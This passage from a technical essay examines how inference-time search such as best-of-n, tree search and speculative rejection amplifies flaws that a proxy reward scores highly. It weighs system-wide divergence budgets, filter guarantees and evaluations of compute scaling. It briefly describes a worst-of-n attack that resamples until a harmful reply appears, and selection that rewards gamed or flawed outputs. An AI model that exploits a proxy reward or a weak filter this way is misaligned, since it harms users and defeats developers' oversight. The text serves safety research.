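Jinnai and colleagues first tried adding a KL term to the selection, but in most cases it did no better than plain best-of-n. They give two reasons. The first is that reliably estimating a large KL divergence takes exponentially many samples. For one prompt, the estimates for 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870. The second is that KL divergence treats two phrasings of the same sentence as unrelated outputs, even if a reader would hardly notice the difference. They prove that the similarity term instead measures the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average and at least, to turn one distribution into another, with similar texts counted as close together.

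The tests of MBR-BoN used general instructions and requests about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 draws and three weak reward models. The rank correlation between these models' scores and those of a stronger reward model, which stood in for true reward, was only 0.32 to 0.40. MBR-BoN outperformed both best-of-n and selection by similarity alone in a wide range of settings.

The method needs no true scores at deployment, and comparing 128 short embeddings takes almost no compute compared with writing the answers. But the team chose w using 1,000 prompts scored by the stronger model, and the best value varied a lot. With one reward model it was 0.05 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. With OASST it was 20 on all three datasets, the highest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

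The penalty can miss a flaw that barely changes an answer's embedding. For example, a solution with one wrong digit probably looks typical. Typical here means typical of the policy that wrote the draws, so an answer gets a similarity bonus for a bad habit that training has made common.

### An anchor inside the search

In tree search, the AlphaZero rule described earlier also penalizes distance from the policy, but the penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows. The piKL algorithm, which Athul Paul Jacob, David Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the penalty fixed. They built it for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. A move's value depends on what the other players do, so a program that plans only against copies of itself can learn conventions that people don't follow.

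In piKL, each player's policy maximizes

E[Q(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of move a, and π₀ is a model trained to imitate human players. The solution has the same form as in KL-penalized training. The values depend on the other players' policies, so the search repeats the calculation for every player over many rounds.

With β fixed, more rounds improve the estimates of Q without weakening the pull toward π₀. In the three-answer example with values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5, the policy chooses C 21% of the time after any number of rounds. Under the AlphaZero rule, C's share was already 88% at 100 simulations.

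In Diplomacy without messages between players, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation alone did and played much better. In chess and Go, a KL-regularized tree search predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone and also played better. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues then built the method into self-play training for an agent, Diplodocus. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating.

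These results show that a fixed penalty inside the search doesn't have to reduce performance. They are weaker evidence about flawed rewards, because the rules of Diplomacy define the score exactly and only the estimates of future value can be wrong. The method needs many human games to imitate, and a value and a probability for every move the search considers. The penalty limits training as well as search, because the anchor remains the imitation model while the rest of the agent improves. But like any KL penalty, it can still make a rare move far more likely if the move's value is badly overestimated.

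### Training that expects a known search

None of these rules changes the trained policy. InfAlign, the method of Balashankar and colleagues, changes the policy and leaves the search as it is. Suppose the developer knows that the system will run a particular procedure T, such as best-of-4. InfAlign looks for the policy that maximizes

(win rate of T applied to π over T applied to π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

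Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-penalized training solves this problem if the developer first transforms the reward. The ideal reward for an output is how much the win rate after search would change if the policy made that output slightly more likely. This reward depends on the policy itself, so the exact solution is circular and takes too much compute for real models. In practice, they replace each score with its proxy quantile u, estimated from 100 reference outputs per prompt, apply a fixed function to u, and train as usual.

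For best-of-4 the function is e^(10u). Moving an output from quantile 0.9 to 1.0 raises its reward 55 times as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes sense because best-of-4 usually discards middling outputs. For worst-of-n the function is −e^(−10u), and moving an output from quantile 0 to 0.1 raises its reward 148 times as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. Worst-of-n models an attacker who asks for the same harmful thing many times and keeps the worst reply. The developer can't limit the attacker's number of draws, so training is one of the few ways to prepare.

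The team trained a PaLM-2 model and used a larger one as the judge, whose choices matched human preferences about 77% of the time. With four draws, the best-of-n win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries. The worst-of-n win rate for harmlessness was up to 5% higher. The team had chosen the functions by calculation on a simple mathematical model, and they also worked on the PaLM-2 model.

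With 100 reference outputs, the estimated quantile u can be off by up to 0.14 at 95% confidence, and an error that large changes e^(10u) about fourfold. The method also can't distinguish an output at the 99.5th percentile from a flawed one above the 99.9th, even though it rewards the highest-ranked outputs most.

The KL penalty in InfAlign applies to π, not to T(π). Balashankar and colleagues justify it as a way to preserve the starting model's abilities, not as a limit on the deployed system. At the same training divergence, the method can move the deployed system farther from the reference than training that ignores the search. Suppose two policies are both 0.65 nats from the reference. The first has the exp(5u) shape. The second, a crude stand-in for the effect of the transformation, puts 56% of its probability on the top tenth of outputs and leaves the rest in proportion. After best-of-4,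 the first is 2.00 nats from the reference and the second is 2.27. If the developer later switches to best-of-64, the second reaches 4.90 nats, although its training divergence is still 0.65. Training for a known search improves the match between training and search but does not limit their combined divergence from the reference.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes a similar method that needs less computation. It multiplies the standard training update for each output by a weight that depends on the search. In reinforcement learning, when a perfect selector chooses among N attempts, the weight for a problem that the model solves with probability p is N(1 − p)^(N−1). This is the derivative, with respect to p, of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At N = 100 the weight is about 37 for p = 0.01 and almost zero for p = 0.5, so training concentrates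 on the problems that the search doesn't already solve reliably.

For best-of-N, an output's weight is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of outputs that score lower. This equals the density ratio of best-of-N at the output's proxy quantile. With N = 8, a median output gets a weight of 0.06 and the best one gets 8.

The weights require almost no extra computation, but they make training noisier and don't account for how raising one output's probability affects the others in the search. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive weight formulas only for simple selection and majority voting, and they expect that some agentic systems will have no such formula.

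Training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems within 64 attempts lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%, but raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%. In reinforcement learning, accuracy with 32 attempts rose from 35.8% to 40.0%, with standard errors of about two points. The gains under majority voting were also small relative to the noise.

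The weights contain no term for distance from a reference policy, so any limit has to come from the underlying training algorithm. An experiment with a protein-writing model shows why a limit matters. The score depended on how strongly a protein repels water, with a modest peak at 0.35, a heavy penalty around 0.5 and a narrow, higher peak at 0.75. Standard reinforcement learning stayed at the modest peak and scored 3.2 per sample, while training for best-of-8 crossed the gap and scored 9.8. The higher peak was a real improvement because the score was the goal by definition. If it had been an error in the proxy reward, training for best-of-8 would have moved the policy onto the error, and standard training would mostly have missed it.

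## Should the limit be set for the whole system?

Each method in the previous section limits either how far training moves the policy or how far search moves it, and leaves the other stage uncounted. A system-wide limit would cover both. Let π₀ be the reference policy, π the trained policy and T(π) the distribution of outputs that users receive after search. Training penalties keep KL(π ‖ π₀) small. A system-wide conservatism budget B would instead require

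KL(T(π) ‖ π₀) ≤ B

With a limit on the whole system, the developer measures the distance after search, and always from the original reference policy, even after several rounds of retraining. The formula uses KL divergence because training penalties do, but a developer could set the same kind of limit on density ratios or measured harm.

### How subtraction overspends the budget

Suppose the limit on divergence is 4.5 nats, and training has had the same effect as best-of-16 sampling with the proxy reward that the deployed system also uses to select answers. Training alone uses 1.84 nats, which leaves 2.66. That is the divergence of best-of-38, so a developer who adds the divergences of the two stages would allow 38 draws at deployment.

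Best-of-38 on the regularized policy is best-of-608 on the reference policy, and its output distribution diverges from the reference by 5.41 nats. The full budget of 4.5 nats corresponds to about best-of-244 on the reference policy. Training already accounts for a factor of 16, so the system can draw only 15 answers at deployment and stay within the budget.

| Rule | Draws allowed | Equivalent on the reference policy | Total KL (nats) | How often a top-scoring one-in-1,000 flaw is returned |
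|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the training divergence | 38 | best-of-608 | 5.41 | 46% |
| Compose the two stages | 15 | best-of-240 | 4.48 | 21% |

Subtraction exceeds the budget by only 0.9 nats, but users see the flaw more than twice as often.

The error is larger when training concentrates on the flaw. In the earlier example, training makes the one-in-1,000 flaw ten times as common at a divergence of 0.014 nats. Subtracting this from the 4.5-nat budget leaves almost all of it, which allows about 240 draws, but the true total reaches 4.5 nats at 73 draws.

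### The anchor problem

Most limits on search, including soft best-of-n, the chi-squared rule and the similarity bonus, measure distance from whichever policy supplies the samples. When the developer retrains that policy, the measured distance resets to zero.

Suppose a developer limits search to best-of-16 and trains each new release to reproduce the selected outputs of the previous one. If the imitation is perfect and the proxy reward stays the same, every release passes the same best-of-16 check.

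| Release | KL from the current policy (nats) | Equivalent on the original reference | KL from the original reference (nats) | How often a top-scoring one-in-a-million flaw is returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1.84 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1.84 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.84 | best-of-65,536 | 10.09 | 6.3% |

Safety filters have the same problem. Wachi and colleagues prove that at most a fraction ε²/(b²·q) of the outputs that pass a filter are unsafe, where ε is the filter's root-mean-square error, b its cutoff and q the share of outputs that pass. With ε at 0.1, b at 0.8 and q at 0.4, the limit is about 4%. But ε is an average over the outputs of the policy that feeds the filter. If retraining moves the policy toward outputs that the filter scores less accurately and ε doubles, the limit rises to about 16%, even though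 the filter is the same.

InfAlign keeps its anchor fixed, but its penalty measures the trained policy before search. Penalizing the policy after search, with KL(T(π) ‖ π₀), would fix this in principle. Training would then require the probability of each output after search, which has a simple formula for best-of-n but not for an agent that revises its work.

A reference policy can also become outdated. After several years it may be far less capable than its successors, and much of the measured distance from it will be improvement. A developer can reasonably adopt a new reference policy if its ordinary outputs are tolerable and the proxy reward scores them roughly correctly, since that was the reason for trusting the first one. The value of this check depends on how many outputs are reviewed. If a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs and finds no flaw, the flaw rate could still be as high as 0.3%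 at 95% confidence. At that rate, best-of-1,000 on the new reference policy would return such a flaw about 95% of the time.

### Three ways to keep the account

The first option is to track total KL divergence. For best-of-n, the composition formula gives this total and correctly accounts for overlap between the two stages, whatever score each stage uses.

A KL limit still allows a lot of harm if the system departs from the reference policy mainly on rare outputs. Within a limit of 4.5 nats, a system can raise a flaw from one in 1,000 outputs to 74% of them, or from one in a million to 37%. Harmless changes of style can also raise KL, and for retries with feedback a developer has only a loose upper bound on it.

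The second option is to multiply density ratios. An output's ratio to the reference policy is the product of two factors:

T(π)/π₀ = T(π)/π × π/π₀

If training makes no output more than 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, and best-of-15 makes none more than 15 times as likely as under the trained policy, the whole system makes none more than 240 times as likely as under the reference policy. With a system limit of 240, training that uses 16 therefore leaves 240/16 = 15 for search. Under this limit, a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can't exceed 0.024%, and average harm can't exceed 240 times its average under the reference policy. Multiplying is safe only for the largest ratios, not for averages such as coverage coefficients.

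Developers usually can't find the largest ratio that training has produced, because it may belong to an output that nobody has sampled. A KL penalty also allows very large ratios. Like KL divergence, the ratio counts harmless changes of style. For stepwise search, the limit is too high to be useful. This method suits very little besides a quantilizer followed by best-of-n, where both limits are known.

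The third option is to measure harm directly as search effort rises. Wachi and colleagues' experiment shows that this can take little compute for best-of-n. They sampled 256 responses per prompt once, then shuffled each set 100 times and recorded which response the system would have returned from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. With the Beaver reward model, the proxy reward rose with more draws, while scores from a separate judge that penalized unsafe and unresponsive answers fell.

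They also derive an early warning from the same data. Let a be the chance that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above some high cutoff, and let b be the chance for an unsafe draw. As long as n·a is below 1,

P(unsafe) ≥ (1 − n·a) · (1 − e^(−n·b))

If a system draws 256 responses, and on average 0.1 safe and 2 unsafe responses score above the cutoff, it returns an unsafe response at least 78% of the time.

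Direct measurement misses harms that the judge can't recognize and flaws too rare for the test to catch. To show at 95% confidence that best-of-64 returns a flawed output less than once in 1,000 answers, a developer needs about 3,000 selected answers with no flaw, which takes 192,000 draws. An average over prompts can also hide a total failure on a few of them. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe outputs have the heavier tail on a share ρ of prompts, the overall unsafe rate eventually reaches at least ρ. With ρ at 1%, the system might fail almost every time on those prompts while the overall rate stays near 1%. Shuffling a fixed set of responses doesn't work for tree search or retries with feedback, because earlier scores change what the system writes next, so the developer has to run the whole search at each level of effort.

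A budget exists to limit harm, so a developer who can measure harm should set the limit on it directly. KL divergence is still useful as an early warning, because it can show drift across releases before any test finds a harmful output. Density ratios are the best choice where a guarantee matters and every stage has a known cap.

### Search effort can grow without retraining

Best-of-n with thousands of draws used to take too much computation for ordinary use, which itself acted as a limit. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes much of that computation. The method starts thousands of answers at once. When the graphics processor (GPU) is about to run out of memory, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the system abandons the worst. It repeats this as the remaining answers get longer, then returns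 the completed answer with the highest score.

The method works because an unfinished answer's score partly predicts its final score. In an example with 1,000 responses to one prompt, an ideal cutoff after 256 tokens would have kept the best response and saved about 85% of the tokens. In the main tests, the method reached a reward on one GPU that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match.

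A single GPU could hold best-of-120, so the matching systems drew between 1,920 and 3,840 answers. On the same hardware, divergence from the policy that supplies the draws therefore rises from 3.80 nats to between 6.56 and 7.25. A top-scoring flaw found in one in 1,000 outputs would appear in 85% to 98% of final answers instead of 11%, provided that it also scores well enough at the start to survive the early cuts. The team changed no model weights, so a limit on training would not measure this increase.

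More selection did no visible harm in these tests. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the method's answers were preferred to best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average, slightly more than the 63% for best-of-3,840 against the same baseline. The win rate was lowest, at 55.5%, for the one model that already had instruction training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's shorter answers, which leave fewer chances to reject anything. Training that had already moved the model toward high-reward answers would also lower the win rate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

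### What developers and institutes test

OpenAI offers some models in a "Pro" mode, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computation. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, its April 2026 safety report on the model, OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

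OpenAI had reasoned the same way about GPT-5 in 2025, but it also ran the biological tests on the parallel version, because the model was close to a risk threshold and parallel computation can raise scores. For o3-pro, also in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the newer card in *GPT 5.5*, considers the use of proxies fine in most cases.

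Testing the underlying model is a good enough proxy for testing the full mode when violations are rare. If a mode picks one of ten independent answers, it can make a violation at most ten times as common. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary ChatGPT conversations might break its harassment policy, before other safeguards act. Ten draws could raise that to at most 0.56%, so testing the underlying model is enough for ordinary traffic. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, about 18% of answers failed the harassment test. A set of ten answers would then contain at least one violation up to 86% of the time. How often the user sees a violation depends on the selector, so only a test of the full mode can measure it.

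*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work on larger token budgets by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular. Models released since November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a risk threshold.

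AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, reports an even larger effect. When the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that frontier models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports results as a curve.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, looked beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The gains below are averages over the models, and they varied widely from model to model.

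| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Tested token budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
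| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These figures overstate what a user would get, because an agent could submit up to 999 answers and received credit for its best one. When the team counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

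*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 report on an agent-testing exercise, found less effect. A much larger token budget brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the model seemed to use the extra tokens unproductively.

Readers often can't tell from a published score which system produced it. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, accepts best-of-k scores as upper bounds for judging risk. But it objects that developers publish them without stating the token budget, the surrounding software and the sampling method, so nobody can compare them with single-attempt scores.

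Most of this work supports testing the whole system, which is a weaker demand than limiting it. AISI measures what a model can do with more computation, but not how far the outputs have moved from a trusted policy or whether selection makes flawed outputs more common.

A similar dispute concerns the training-compute thresholds that regulators use to decide which models need scrutiny. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* concludes that extra computation at deployment does not completely undermine these thresholds. Its returns diminish, and making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at deployment. MIRI found that performance levelled off in every release period it studied, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at the largest budget. Even if MIRI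 is right about capability, a flaw can become common after far less search than a weak model needs to match a strong one.

### The case against a system-wide limit

KL divergence predicts harm poorly, so a budget in nats may rule out harmless systems and allow harmful ones. This is a good reason to choose a different unit, but not to measure the policy before search, because a developer who measures harm must still choose between testing a single draw from the policy and testing the output users receive after search.

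A second objection is that selection by a sound, independent check needs no cap. Suppose one output in a million is a correct proof, and a proof checker accepts only correct ones. A system that keeps trying until it succeeds moves 13.8 nats from the reference policy, three times the budget above, and every proof it returns is correct. Developers should exempt this kind of selection from the limit, but only for the property that the check covers.

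Suppose 1% of a model's programs are insecure, and insecure programs pass the tests 10% of the time while the others pass 2% of the time. Among the passing programs, 4.8% are insecure. Retrying until a program passes therefore makes insecure programs nearly five times as common, and the tests can't detect the increase. With a pass-or-fail check like this one, more attempts can't push the share above 4.8%. A limit on the measured share of insecure programs would catch the increase without capping the number of attempts.

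The hardest objection to answer is the loss of capability. In the budget example, the cap reduces 38 draws to 15. If the proxy reward measures quality well and quality varies smoothly, little capability is lost, since the mean proxy quantile falls only from 0.998 to 0.996. But if the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 outputs are correct solutions to a hard problem rather than flawed outputs, the cap lowers the chance of finding one from 46% to 21%, just as it does for flawed ones. A calculation from divergence gives the same result whether these outputs are correct or flawed, so a developer has to look at them and judge whether they are good.

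A single cap for every use would be a poor design. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as in code and mathematics, and less where feedback is weak or delayed. A reliable check also makes selection safer, so a strict limit would reduce performance least on the tasks that need it most, such as open-ended answers ranked by a learned reward model. This won't always hold, because a coding agent that can read a faulty test gets strong feedback toward the wrong goal.

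The objection that developers don't control how many samples a customer draws is partly right. Anyone with access to a model can call it 10,000 times and choose among the results using their own score. The cost is modest. AISI's cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens averaged around $10 each. Someone who has downloaded the weights is limited only by computing power. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that heavy use of computation at deployment would make open-weight models somewhat less important. Methods such as speculative rejection work against this effect by reducing the computation that selection requires.

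A developer can still limit the modes it sells and allow for the search customers will add. If it expects customers to select from 100 draws, for example, it can set the training limit a hundred times tighter than it would for single answers. This becomes impractical against a determined customer. To keep the chance of a harmful output below 1% over 10,000 draws, the rate per draw must be below about one in a million, and confirming that takes about 3 million samples with no harmful output. At that point, the developer has to limit the customer instead of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists enforcement against individual accounts and trust-based access among its cybersecurity safeguards. Neither is possible once the weights are public, so a developer who plans to release them has to determine beforehand how much search is safe.
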